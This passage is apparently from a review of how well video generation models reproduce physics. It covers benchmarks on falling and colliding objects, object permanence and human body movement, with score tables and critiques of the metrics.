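Comparing two objects avoids the need to know the scale only if the scale stays fixed. In *PhysQ2QBench*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that an object moving away from the camera appears to cover less distance than it does. In their example, a slight change in depth makes a ratio of 4 between two distances look like 3.67. They trained a program on straight ball tracks to correct for this, and it reduced the average error in relative depth on motion-capture data from 12.5% to 4.6%.

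### Following an object in three dimensions

*RigidBench* also measures depth, using simulated scenes. Its five tasks are a fall, a bounce, a collision between objects rolling down facing ramps, a ball rolling into a row of three objects, and a drop onto a cluster. Eight image-to-video models received the first frame of each of 100 scenes and a short description, with instructions to keep the camera still and avoid slow motion.

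SAM 2 outlined the objects, a second program tracked 20 points on each one, and a third estimated depth. Depth programs give only relative distances, so the researchers used the simulation to fit one scale and one offset for each clip. They resampled every video to 24 frames a second. The main score is the typical error in an object's position, divided by the average distance the moving objects should have travelled.

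| Model | Free fall | Bounce | Ramp collision | Row of objects | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 3.83 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 1.98 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.97 | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| Grok Imagine | 4.58 | 3.27 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 2.30 |
| Veo 3.1 | 4.54 | 3.53 | 1.86 | 0.75 | 2.47 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 5.22 | 3.66 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 2.63 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 5.30 | 3.70 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.64 |
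| Kling 3.0 | 5.02 | 3.89 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 2.76 |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 5.74 | 4.02 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 2.84 |

Free fall had the largest error for every model, although it involves only one moving object. The paper's explanation is that an early mistake in a fall affects every later position, whereas a collision is over quickly, but this can't be the whole explanation. A ball that hung in the air would never be farther from its correct position than the height of the drop, so it would score about 1 at most. Scores of 4 or 5 imply errors of 2 to 3 m in a drop of 50 to 70 cm. Some objects may have flown off, but a tracked point that slipped from the ball to a distant wall would also produce errors this large. The free-fall scores are therefore weak evidence that models generate falls less accurately than collisions.

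As in the liquid tests, the simulation shows only one possible outcome, because the first frame doesn't reveal how bouncy or slippery an object is.

Picture similarity was a poor measure of how accurately objects moved. The two Seedance models followed the objects' paths best, but their frames looked least like the simulation's. Wan2.2 5B had the most similar frames. PhysResponse showed the same problem with a control in which Li and colleagues repeated the first frame for the whole clip. This still image scored better than all ten models on two standard measures of picture similarity.

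### Training models on correct motion

Four of these studies also tried to correct the errors with extra training. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for Wan 5B on only 100 simulated drops of a single ball. The model's average effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². Its average lag in the two-ball scenes, which weren't in the training set, shrank from −4.2 to −1.0 frames.

RigidBench reports that retraining Wan2.2 5B on 5,000 simulated videos reduced its average position error from 2.64 to 2.11. The paper used the same 100 test scenes to choose the best of several saved versions of the model and to measure its error, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

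In the PISA study, Li and colleagues retrained Open-Sora, an open model unrelated to OpenAI's Sora, on 5,000 simulated videos of falling objects. On the filmed drops, this reduced the distance between the centres of the generated and real objects from 0.175 to 0.076 on the study's scale. Further training that rewarded similarity to the simulated motion reduced it to 0.067.

The model had still not learned a general rule. On drops from greater heights or distances than those in training, its average timing error rose from about 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. To test how it handled unknown scale, Li and colleagues then trained it on scenes with a wide range of depths and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. One picture fits several combinations of height and distance, so the landing times should vary in a predictable way. The individual falls were consistent with some possible height and distance,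 but the spread of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures.

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, tried to reward the law itself. They worked with falls, two kinds of throw, and slides up and down a ramp, all of which have constant acceleration. RAFT's estimate of optical flow, φ, stood in for velocity. Under constant acceleration the velocity changes by the same amount at each step, so

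φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁ = 0

The training penalised departures from zero. This formula works without the scale if the object stays at about the same distance from the camera. It also doesn't contain the value of g, so a ball falling under the Moon's gravity satisfies it too, and so does a ball that doesn't move.

When Le and colleagues used the penalty alone, objects vanished from the clips, since an empty scene has no motion to penalise. They therefore added a reward for matching the visual features of a simulated video. They describe this as conservation of mass, although it measures appearance.

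The starting model was a version of Open-Sora that the researchers had already trained on 50,000 simulated videos. It received text and the first four frames as input. With both rewards, its velocity error fell by 5.9% and its acceleration error by 8.5%. The motion penalty alone had reduced the acceleration error by 23.8%, but the resulting model made objects disappear.

### When a small change of shape changes the outcome

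A model can sometimes get the right result by always producing the same outcome, such as an object falling off a table. Li and colleagues designed GeoFlip, published in October 2026, to expose this. It contains 482 pairs of simulated scenes. The two scenes in a pair have the same prompt, masses and friction, but a visible difference in shape or position reverses the outcome. In one pair, an object should stay put when it overhangs its support by 39 cm and fall when it overhangs by 79 cm. Wan2.2 made it fall both times. In another pair, a chair with its legs closer together should tip over, but MiniMax-H3 kept both chairs upright.

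The researchers tested 16 image-to-video models, and their main comparison covers 442 scenes. A model, GPT-6 Astra, identified the event in each clip from eight frames, and a program then compared that event with the simulation. A separate score gives the share of clips in which nothing bent, vanished, appeared or changed its support.

Wan2.2 14B had the highest event score, 28.0%, followed by LingBot-World-Fast with 26.7% and HunyuanVideo-1.5 with 24.4%. The score gives equal weight to each possible outcome, so a model that always produced the same outcome in a two-outcome task would score 50%. Even the best average was far lower, so repeating one outcome cannot fully explain the scores. Many clips must have shown neither outcome clearly enough for the judge to recognise it.

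Some models did much better on particular tasks. LingBot-World-Fast scored 64.5% on questions of support. When the top block of a stack was shifted by 18 cm, LingBot-World-Fast correctly changed the outcome from stable to collapsed, while Wan2.2 showed the stack collapsing in both versions. Wan2.2 had the highest score on contact and impact, at 40.6%.

The event scores look fairly reliable. A second judge, Anthropic's Opus, identified the correct event in 94% of the simulated reference videos, and the two judges' event scores for the same model differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Their scores for whether objects stayed intact differed by 15 points, so those scores are better for ranking models than for estimating how often objects bend.

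PhysResponse uses a stricter measure, counting a success only when a model gets both halves of a pair right. It has 51 pairs, whose halves differ in conditions such as speed, friction or the position of an object. The best result was 42.1%, from Wan2.2 14B, even with detailed prompts in which Li and colleagues described the expected outcome.

### What newer models do better

GeoFlip ran older and newer versions of four model families on the same scenes, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

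| Older → newer version | Correct event (%) | Objects intact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo → HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 10.3 → 24.4 | 10.9 → 29.1 |
| SkyReels V1 → V2 | 4.2 → 19.2 | 5.3 → 13.8 |
| Wan2.1 14B → Wan2.2 14B | 22.5 → 28.0 | 41.8 → 34.4 |
| CogVideoX-5B → CogVideoX1.5-5B | 19.9 → 15.2 | 14.8 → 0.0 |

Three of the four families improved at producing the right event, but only two also got better at keeping objects intact. Larger models are not reliably better either. In *Principia*, Wan2.2 14B scored twice as high overall as the 5B version but lower on pushing a block.

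The newest models may have reduced slow falling. In PhysResponse, Li and colleagues estimated each clip's effective gravity by rerunning the scene in a simulator with different values of g until the motion matched. When they asked MiniMax-H3 for the Moon's gravity, the best match was 11.8 m/s². The model didn't follow the prompt, but the fall was slightly faster than on Earth, not several times slower. This is only one clip, and nobody has repeated the 2025 ball drops with the latest models.

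The most recent results come from PhysQ2QBench, dated November 2026, which covers solid objects along with liquids, light, heat and magnetism. The two proprietary models it tested averaged 3.41 out of 5 for showing the expected event, against 2.53 for the six open models. The proprietary models scored 0.69, against 0.31 for the open models, on whether changing the starting conditions had the right effect, such as a ball landing later when it is released from higher up.

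Video models still often make objects in the same scene behave too much alike. Cui and colleagues found this error in 77% of MiniMax-H3's videos and 74% of Seedance 2.5's. In the median video, Seedance 2.5 showed about a third of the difference between objects that the physical law predicts, and MiniMax-H3 showed about a sixth. Veo 3.1 made a similar error in *Principia*, where a long and a short pendulum swung at almost the same rate.

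## Object permanence: things that vanish, multiply or change while hidden

Object permanence means that hidden objects continue to exist and keep their number and identity. When a ball rolls behind a box, for example, a video has to show it coming out at the right place and time. Researchers test video models for object permanence with scenes adapted from experiments on babies.

### What the tests borrow from infant research

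The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants acquire object permanence gradually, by handling things. Later experimenters found signs of it at an earlier age by testing whether babies looked longer at an impossible event, such as a hidden object failing to block a moving screen, than at a possible one. Using this method, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported in 1985 that five-month-olds expect a hidden object to continue to exist.

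The video tests use the same scenes but a different measure. Testers give a video generator the start of an event and have it generate the rest.

What should happen is usually easy to work out. Suppose a ball 6 cm wide rolls at 0.5 m/s behind a screen 30 cm wide. It is completely out of sight while it travels 30 − 6 = 24 cm, which takes

0.24 / 0.5 = 0.48 s

or about 12 frames at 24 frames per second. It should then appear at the far edge with the same size, colour and direction. An object at rest should be where it was before something covered it, and an object in a closed container should be wherever the container is now.

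### The kinds of error

The best-known early examples come from the clips OpenAI published with the first Sora in February 2024. Besides the man in the tan shirt who never reappears, Marcus pointed to a group of wolf pups that "wink in and out of existence". He predicted that more data would not fix these errors, because nobody can give the model a binding rule against creating or removing objects. When OpenAI released Sora more widely later that year, Marcus cited a reviewer's tests as evidence that the problems remained.

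Most of the newer examples in the table below come from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*.

| Error | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance in plain view | The front ball of a rack vanishes when another ball hits it | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 |
| Failure to re-emerge | A man walks behind another man and is gone when the camera pans round | Sora (2024) |
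| Re-emergence in the wrong place | A cup carries a ball to the back of a turntable, but the ball turns up under the front cup | Seedance 2.5 |
| Changed number or identity | Three balls roll into tunnels and four come out | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 |
| New objects in a re-revealed area | A screen slides off an empty patch of floor and three objects are standing there | Seedance 2.5 |

Errors in which an object fails to reappear take the most care to identify. A ball that doesn't come out from behind a screen may have stopped there. Its absence is an error only if the hidden area comes back into view without the ball, or if nothing could have stopped the ball.

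### WROP: a test of permanence and solidity

Zhang and colleagues published their benchmark, WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), in September 2026. It has 150 scene generators, small Blender programs that can each produce thousands of versions of one scene with different colours, materials and lighting. Three of the six task families test permanence, and the other three test solidity.

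| Task family | Tests | Generators | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving behind something | Permanence | 26 | A ball rolls through a tunnel |
| Covering a still scene | Permanence | 29 | A curtain closes over a row of objects and reopens |
| Hiding in a container | Permanence | 35 | Three cups change places, one with a ball under it |
| Meeting a barrier | Solidity | 20 | A tall vehicle reaches a low beam |
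| Losing support | Solidity | 21 | A trapdoor opens under a ball |
| Colliding | Solidity | 19 | A ball strikes a rack of six |

The test has 300 questions, two from each generator. A typical question is a five-second animation cut in half. The model receives the first half and a text prompt, and must generate the second half, which contains the key event. Zhang and colleagues set the motion by hand instead of using a physics engine, so the reference videos show the right kind of outcome, but the speeds may not be exact.

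The 14 models tested were of three types. Four continue a video from its last frame. Three "reference-to-video" models use the first half of the video as a guide and generate the whole event afresh. The other seven are editing models, which repaint the frames they receive. An editing model's output covers the same stretch of time as its input, so it can't properly show what happens next. Half of the models therefore started at a disadvantage that has little to do with object permanence.

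Twenty raters saw the first half, the prompt and two anonymous continuations, and chose the better one or called them about equal. The researchers converted 361 such choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. On this scale, the chance that raters prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings.

| Model | Type | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
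| Wan 3.0 Prime | Reference | 1724 | 1629–1865 |
| MiniMax H3 | Reference | 1724 | 1645–1838 |
| PWM-WROP | Continuation | 1680 | 1604–1782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Reference | 1650 | 1554–1752 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Editing | 1518 | 1425–1622 |
| Wan-VACE 14B | Editing | 1507 | 1430–1591 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Editing | 1493 | 1404–1573 |
| Kling O3 Pro | Editing | 1471 | 1404–1534 |
| Grok Imagine | Continuation | 1457 | 1363–1555 |
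| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continuation | 1453 | 1364–1546 |
| Cosmos3 Super | Editing | 1409 | 1318–1489 |
| LTX-2.3 Dev | Editing | 1399 | 1298–1482 |
| HY-OmniWeaving | Editing | 1269 | 1159–1344 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continuation | 1248 | 1137–1316 |

The top four are clearly ahead of most of the others, but their intervals overlap too much to rank them against each other.

### The hidden row and other failures

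In the hidden-row task, three different objects stand in a line and a screen slides in front of them. The model has to continue the video and show the same three objects in the same order when the screen moves away.

Seedance 2.5 generated a screen that was too large and put it over an empty part of the scene, leaving the original objects partly visible beside it. When the screen moved on, all three objects appeared in the area that had been empty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model removes hidden objects and later generates them again. Part of the error may have a simpler cause. A reference-to-video model redraws the whole scene, so it can lose the original layout before anything is hidden, as the misplaced screen suggests.

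The turntable task tests whether a model keeps a hidden ball with its container or in its original position. Three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and half a turn moves that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5 animated the turn correctly, but then showed the cup now at the front being lifted to reveal the ball.

The solidity tasks produced equally basic errors. In one, a ball rolls towards a panel with a hole half as wide as the ball. In the videos from Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, the ball went through anyway. In another, a plate slides out from under a ball, which should fall at once. Seedance 2.5 removed the whole support structure, and the ball hung in the air for several frames before sinking slowly. In a video from Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, seven pool balls became at least twelve before they collided.

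Zhang and colleagues divide these failures into "representation dropout", in which the model loses track of objects, and "causal decoupling", in which each event looks reasonable but does not have the right effect on the next. The boundary between the two is unclear. For example, Zhang and colleagues count the ball that passes through the small hole as dropout, although the ball and the panel are both in view when it happens.

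### Why a high rating doesn't mean a high success rate

An Elo rating measures only how often raters preferred a model's clips to those of other models. If two of three hidden objects vanish in one clip and all three vanish in another, raters may prefer the first, but both clips have failed. For example, Seedance 2.5 had the highest rating on the barrier tasks, even though it generated a ball passing through a hole half the ball's width.

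The raters also judged prompt adherence, natural motion and permanence together, so a clip could win because its movement was smoother. They saw at most about a sixth of each model's 300 clips, because each model took part in only 50 to 52 comparisons.

In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) provide an absolute measure for a narrower set of events. They used a game engine to render falls, collisions and balls that roll behind an object and reappear. A generated clip passes only if no object disappears and the background, motion, appearance, shape and physical plausibility all meet thresholds the researchers set using human ratings.

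MiniMax H3, which tied for first place in WROP, passed 36% of the time when given one frame and a text prompt, the best result among the open models tested. Cosmos3-Super passed 19% of the time with one frame and 30% with five frames, which show the ball's speed and direction. These rates understate how often objects persisted, because a clip can also fail for a flickering background, which was common in MiniMax H3's clips.

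### What training on 1.5 million clips achieved

PWM-WROP, which placed third in WROP, is the researchers' own model. They started with Cosmos3-Nano, an open Nvidia model with 16 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.5 million clips, 10,000 from each generator. As in the test, the model received the first half of each clip and learned to predict the second.

PWM-WROP was the highest-rated continuation model, 222 points above Grok Imagine. By the formula above, raters would prefer its clip to Grok Imagine's about 78% of the time. Its picture was only 320 by 192 pixels, compared with at least 1280 by 720 for Grok Imagine and the three reference-to-video models. It also passed the hidden-row, turntable and small-hole examples that Seedance 2.5 failed.

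This is some evidence that data can help, at least when the data consist of the right events. But the test questions came from the same 150 generators as the training clips, so the model may have learned how these particular scenes end without learning a principle that would carry over to a man walking behind another man. The 14 models also didn't include the unmodified Cosmos3-Nano, so the ratings don't show how much the training added.

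The benefits also appear uneven. PWM-WROP ranked first when something covered a still scene, third in the other two permanence families and eighth in collisions. Each family had only 36 to 96 comparisons, so these ranks are rough.

### When the camera looks away

An object can also leave view because the camera turns. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 videos in which a target is visible, goes off screen and returns. In 196 of them, made with a game engine, an observer turns away from a moving target and later sees it again. In the other 164, a real camera pans away from a process such as salt dissolving or a candle burning, then pans back.

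The study, published in June 2026, tested ten open models. Each received the first frame, and most also received a text prompt. Seven accepted instructions about camera movement, while the other three relied on the prompt. The researchers used SAM 3, the tracking program from the solid-object tests, to look for the target after its return. If n is the number of frames after the return and pᵢ is the program's confidence that the target is in frame i, counted as zero when it finds nothing, the Object Reappearance Score is

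(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each target kept its identity, path and state while off screen.

| Model | Camera accuracy (0–100) | Object Reappearance Score | Memory questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 69.9 | 0.582 | 55.6 |
| LingBot-World | 37.4 | 0.381 | 42.1 |
| LTX-Video | 17.1 | 0.330 | 57.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 29.8 | 0.328 | 36.8 |
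| Stable Virtual Camera | 65.2 | 0.294 | 29.6 |
| FantasyWorld | 27.2 | 0.276 | 37.1 |
| HunyuanGameCraft | 54.2 | 0.266 | 48.4 |
| CogVideoX | 12.0 | 0.251 | 42.7 |
| Open-Sora | 16.8 | 0.182 | 48.3 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 17.3 | 0.157 | 36.5 |

LTX-Video did best on the memory questions mainly because its camera hardly moved, so objects tended to stay in view and didn't have to be recreated. HunyuanWorldPlay's result is more meaningful because it followed the camera path most closely, but it passed only slightly more than half of the questions.

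Larger turns were harder. In a separate analysis of 80 clips with at least 90° of camera rotation, Stable Virtual Camera followed the camera path almost perfectly but scored 0.012 for reappearance, compared with 0.281 for LingBot-World. Stable Virtual Camera is designed to show static scenes from new angles, so a moving target is a severe test for it. The analysis did not include HunyuanWorldPlay.

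The score depends on the words that the researchers give SAM 3, so a score of 0.58 does not mean that the object returned in 58% of clips. On 30 LingBot-World clips, the score was 0.46 with the full description of the target, but 0.17 when the researchers added "a photo of" to the front. SAM 3 also detects anything that fits the description, which need not be the original object.

Chen and colleagues' breakdown of LingBot-World's failures is therefore useful, because it says what went wrong. A clip can count under several headings.

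| Failure | Game-engine scenes | Filmed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Target vanished | 85 | 15 |
| Target changed identity | 49 | 83 |
| Target jumped to another place | 54 | 13 |
| Process reset | 5 | 2 |
| Background invented | 131 | 57 |
| Camera drifted off its path | 72 | 35 |

Targets vanished more often in the game-engine scenes, where the camera generally turned farther. They changed identity more often in the filmed scenes, where they were burning, dissolving or otherwise changing, so the model had to alter them without turning them into different objects.

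Preserving the last view isn't enough for such processes. *World Observer* (2026) distinguishes a "frozen state", in which an object reappears just as the camera left it, from an "impostor state", in which it has changed plausibly but not in the way it should have. The glass that stopped filling while the camera was pointed at a window, described in the section on liquids, was close to a frozen state. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports that freezing was the persistent fault across 9,600 videos from 23 models. MemoBench found few resets, which is compatible with this if "reset" means going back to the start, since a frozen process resumes where it stopped.

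### Why motion misses these errors and depth catches them

Many automatic checks rely on optical flow, which matches points between frames and can detect a chair bending in plain view. When an area comes out from behind something, its points have no match in the earlier frame, so flow is undefined there. These checks usually leave the area out, even though it is where a new object would appear.

Gu, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *GeCo*, added a comparison of depth. Their method applies to static scenes filmed by a moving camera. One program estimates the camera's position and the distance to every visible surface. From these estimates, the method calculates how far away each surface in one frame should be when seen from the camera position of another. If the frame shows a surface at distance D and the other frame implies a distance D′, the error is

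s = |D − D′| / D

Suppose the camera passes a pillar that briefly hides an empty stretch of wall 3 m away. When the wall reappears, a vase stands in front of it, 2 m from the camera. The depth error at the vase is |2 − 3| / 2 = 0.5. Optical flow between the frames before and after the pillar blocks the view can't match the vase to anything in the earlier frame.

GeCo combines this with a motion error m, which is the optical flow left over after subtracting the effect of the camera's movement:

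total error = √(m² + s²)

Where the two frames don't show the same surface, m counts as zero and only depth contributes.

To test the method, Gu and colleagues made OccluBench, a set of 30 clips in which an empty area goes out of sight and comes back with an object in it. They also warped real footage of objects to imitate bending. The table shows each measure's average precision in locating the faulty pixels, where 100% is perfect.

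| Measure | New object in a re-revealed area | Warped object |
|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 4.4% | 64.9% |
| Depth only | 62.4% | 25.6% |
| Both | 83.5% | 60.6% |

Motion error failed almost completely on new objects, so a low motion error is almost no evidence of permanence. Depth error misses changes in colour. If a red vase came back blue, with the same shape and position, its depth error would be zero. The researchers also introduced these faults themselves, and the faults that models make may be less clear-cut.

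They then applied GeCo to 2,560 clips that eight models generated from text alone. Veo 3.1 had a lower total error than Sora 2 in all four kinds of scene, for example 0.214 against 0.297 outdoors. These figures combine bending with permanence errors and also include physically possible motion. For example, models often made a globe spin when the prompt described a static scene, and GeCo counted the spinning as an error. LTX-Video's score again benefited because its camera barely moved.

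### Whether a predictor keeps a record of a hidden object

A generated clip can show that an object has vanished, but not whether the model has lost all information about it. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) looked for that information inside other kinds of video model. They mainly studied V-JEPA 2, which is not a text-to-video product. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into numerical features, and a second network predicts the features of the missing parts without producing an image. The study did not test any diffusion models, the type most text-to-video products use.

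The researchers rendered simple scenes with a ball moving along a row. At a chosen moment, they removed the ball's path from the encoder's input, and the predictor filled in the features of the missing area. They compared its prediction ẑ with the encoder's features for two complete videos, one in which the ball continued (z₁) and one in which it vanished (z₀):

e = (‖ẑ − z₀‖ − ‖ẑ − z₁‖) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖

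A positive value means that the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. For the ViT-H version of V-JEPA 2, the value was positive in 92% of 60 scenes immediately after the ball was hidden and in none about 0.27 seconds later. When the ball was at rest, the share was higher, averaging 41% from about half a second onwards. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97–98%. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the share was 5% after half a second and practically zero after that.

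The encoder retained the information. For 3.5 seconds, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's features, with 91–100% accuracy, whether a box contained a ball. The same classifier found a ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none later. A faint trace remained in the output, but it was too weak to change the result of the comparison.

The result depends partly on the test. When the researchers also hid 90% of the surrounding picture, as in the model's original training, ViT-H kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two versions still lost it almost immediately.

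Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which predicts a video piece by piece, showed a similar weakness with containers. After about one second, its predictions favoured the ball being in the box in 97% of scenes when the box was stationary, but in only 53% when the box had moved. Seedance 2.5 made the same kind of mistake with the cups on the turntable, but the two models are so different that the cause may not be the same.

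Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on synthetic scenes with containers. After 3,000 training steps, it always predicted the ball in a moving box in the test scenes, and almost never predicted a ball in a box that had not contained one. As with PWM-WROP, the training and test scenes came from the same generator. Training also made the predictor too likely to predict that a hidden object was still there. In a test without boxes, it often continued to predict a ball even when the final frames showed that the ball had gone.

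The training raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark of possible and impossible events, from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without the container task raised it to 94.3%, and the model trained that way still lost the ball in a closed box in at least 70% of scenes.

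## Human bodies and movement

A human body is harder to check than a ball because its parts move separately while staying attached to each other. In biomechanics, the study of how living bodies move, the requirements fall into three levels. For anatomy, a person has two arms and two legs, and the bones keep their length. For pose, each joint bends only so far, and a hand can't pass through a hip. For movement, speed and acceleration must stay within what muscles and gravity allow.

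### Errors of anatomy, pose and movement

*HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark from Stanford and Peking Universities, uses these three levels to test generated clips of people. The examples in the table come from its results.

| Level | Typical errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Extra limbs, bones that change length | Pika 2.2 duplicated the limbs of a person turning a cartwheel |
| Pose | Joints bent beyond their range, body parts passing through each other | HunyuanVideo 1.5 bent an elbow the wrong way in a backbend |
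| Movement | Impossible speeds, jitter, sudden drops | Wan 2.6 made a tumbling gymnast drop abruptly |

Viewers can spot some of these errors at once, but others need measurement. A limb that shrinks on screen may be normal, because a 25 cm forearm looks only 12.5 cm long when it points 60° out of the picture plane. Sudden drops are easier to judge. At 24 frames per second, a body falling from rest drops less than 1 cm between two frames, so a standing person's hips cannot drop 20 cm from one frame to the next.

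Errors at one level can make checks at the next level meaningless. If a dancer has two left forearms, for example, the left elbow has no single angle to check.

### A test of 51 movements

The *HumanScore* benchmark, first published in April 2026 and since revised, started with the 700 actions in Kinetics-700, a standard collection of labelled videos. Software removed near-duplicates, such as two kinds of golf stroke, and a language model helped to balance the types of movement, which left 120. The researchers then discarded movements that were too abstract or that consistently failed. The remaining 51 range from walking and clapping to handstands and riding a unicycle. Discarding consistent failures probably makes the models look better at human movement in general than they are.

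Each movement has a gentle and an intense version, for a total of 102 prompts. Every prompt describes a single person, and nearly all specify an indoor studio and a fixed camera, including those for mowing a lawn. Thirteen models each generated one clip per prompt from the text alone, producing 1,326 clips.

Three programs then analysed the clips. HADM, a detector trained on pictures of normal and malformed people, checked for extra limbs. MeTRAbs-XL estimated the 3D positions of 87 points on the body, and the researchers fitted a jointed skeleton from the biomechanics software OpenSim to these points. GVHMR estimated the body's surface as a mesh of small triangles.

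Many body-fitting programs keep a person's bones the same length throughout a clip, so their output would not show an arm stretching. The researchers therefore let the proportions of the fitted skeleton vary from frame to frame.

### How the six measures work

There are two measures for each level, and five of the six share a formula. For each frame, the program decides whether there is a violation and how severe it is, from 0 to 1. Frequency is the share of frames that are bad. Severity is the average over the bad frames, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of bad frames divided by the length of the clip. The score is

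100(1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence)

Suppose 12 of a clip's 120 frames are bad, their mean severity is 0.5 and the longest run is 6 frames. Frequency is 0.1 and persistence is 0.05, so the score is

100(1 − 0.05 − 0.15 − 0.01) = 79

A brief but severe fault greatly lowers the score under this formula. If the same clip had only one bad frame, with a severity of 1, it would score about 69.

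For extra limbs, the program multiplies the detector's confidence score for an extra hand, arm, leg or foot by the relative area of its bounding box. The frame is bad if the product exceeds 0.005, and severity reaches 1 when the product is 0.03. The measure doesn't count fingers, so it could miss a hand with six fingers.

Bone length is the measure with its own formula. The program compares the length l of each bone in every frame with its median length L over the clip:

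deviation = |l − L| / L

It averages the deviation over all usable frames and over nine segments: the thighs, shins, upper arms, forearms and torso. If the average is E, the score is 100(1 − E/0.4), with a minimum of zero. An average deviation of 4% scores 90.

For joint range, the researchers took normal limits from the biomechanics literature and allowed an extra 15° for measurement error. Severity is the number of degrees beyond that allowance, divided by half the joint's normal range. For example, if an elbow can normally bend from 0° to 150° and a clip shows it bent 30° backwards, the excess is 15° and the severity is 15/75 = 0.2. A frame counts as bad if its severity is above 0.05.

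Self-collision is the share of the mesh's triangles that cut into another part of the body. Violations start at 1% and reach full severity at 3%. For this measure, the frequency term counts only frames at 3% or more, which reduces the penalty for slight overlaps.

The first movement measure compares the speeds of joints and body segments with human limits. The second, called smoothness, does the same for the joints' angular acceleration, which is how quickly their rotation speeds up or slows down. In both measures, a value 50% above the limit counts as a full violation.

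The smoothness measure averages violations over the whole skeleton, which can move in 37 ways, and gives extra weight to the hips, knees and ankles. A frame counts as bad if the average exceeds 0.05. By the published weights, a sudden jerk in one elbow adds only about 0.02, so the measure would detect jitter across the whole body but not in a single elbow.

### Results for thirteen models

The table gives the average of the two measures at each level. The overall score is the average of the three levels.

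| Model | Anatomy | Pose | Movement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.0 Pro Fast | 93.9 | 86.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 91.0 | 86.6 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 95.2 | 82.9 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Ray 3.0 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| PixVerse 5.5 | 86.9 | 79.1 | 97.2 | 87.8 |
| Hailuo 02 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 84.6 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| Wan 2.6 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
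| Wan 2.2 | 94.0 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Pika 2.2 | 88.2 | 82.7 | 80.5 | 83.8 |
| Sora 2 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 73.5 | 81.7 |
| Kandinsky 5.0 Pro | 86.7 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 81.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 73.8 | 64.3 | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| Real videos | 96.0 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 |

Seedance's score of 92.6 combines how often, how badly and for how long its clips broke the limits, so it can't be converted into a percentage of error-free clips.

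Generated people differ most clearly from real ones in their poses, mainly because of the joints. Real videos scored 99.9 for joint range, compared with 86.8 for Seedance, the best model on this measure, and 58.9 for CogVideoX-5B. Scores fell as the movements became harder.

Sora 2's low movement score averages two very different groups of clips. Its clips averaged 73.1 for smoothness with a standard deviation of 41.7, close to the largest possible for that average on a scale from 0 to 100. Most clips must have scored either very high or very low, with roughly a quarter near zero. A score near zero requires large violations in almost every frame. Constant jitter would produce this, but so would the software failing to fit a skeleton. The researchers warn that a poor fit doesn't by itself prove a fault in the clip.

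Small gaps between scores in the table mean little. When the researchers generated clips three times for 12 of the prompts, Ray averaged 90.2 and HunyuanVideo 87.7, the reverse of their order in the full test. Several of the models have successors, such as Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0, which the test doesn't cover.

### Good pictures with bad movement

The researchers compared their scores with three from VBench, an older benchmark that mainly rates how clips look. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means both scores put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

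| | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Pose | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Movement | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The researchers argue that a third arm or a backward elbow spoils individual frames, so a picture-quality score partly reflects such errors. Jitter, however, can leave every frame looking good. With so few models, correlations of 0.19 to 0.35 cannot be distinguished from no relationship.

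The high correlations for pose are based on averages for whole models, so they aren't evidence that a picture-quality score can be used to detect a wrongly bent elbow in a particular clip. Pictures and poses may also both improve because a developer has better data and more computing power, without one affecting the other.

People's judgments agreed closely with the *HumanScore* rankings, with rank correlations across models close to 1. The researchers collected about 1,200 comparisons from specialists in AI and biomechanics, who chose between two clips made from the same prompt. Few if any pairs went to more than one person, so the study can't show how closely the specialists agreed with each other.

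### Checks against real people

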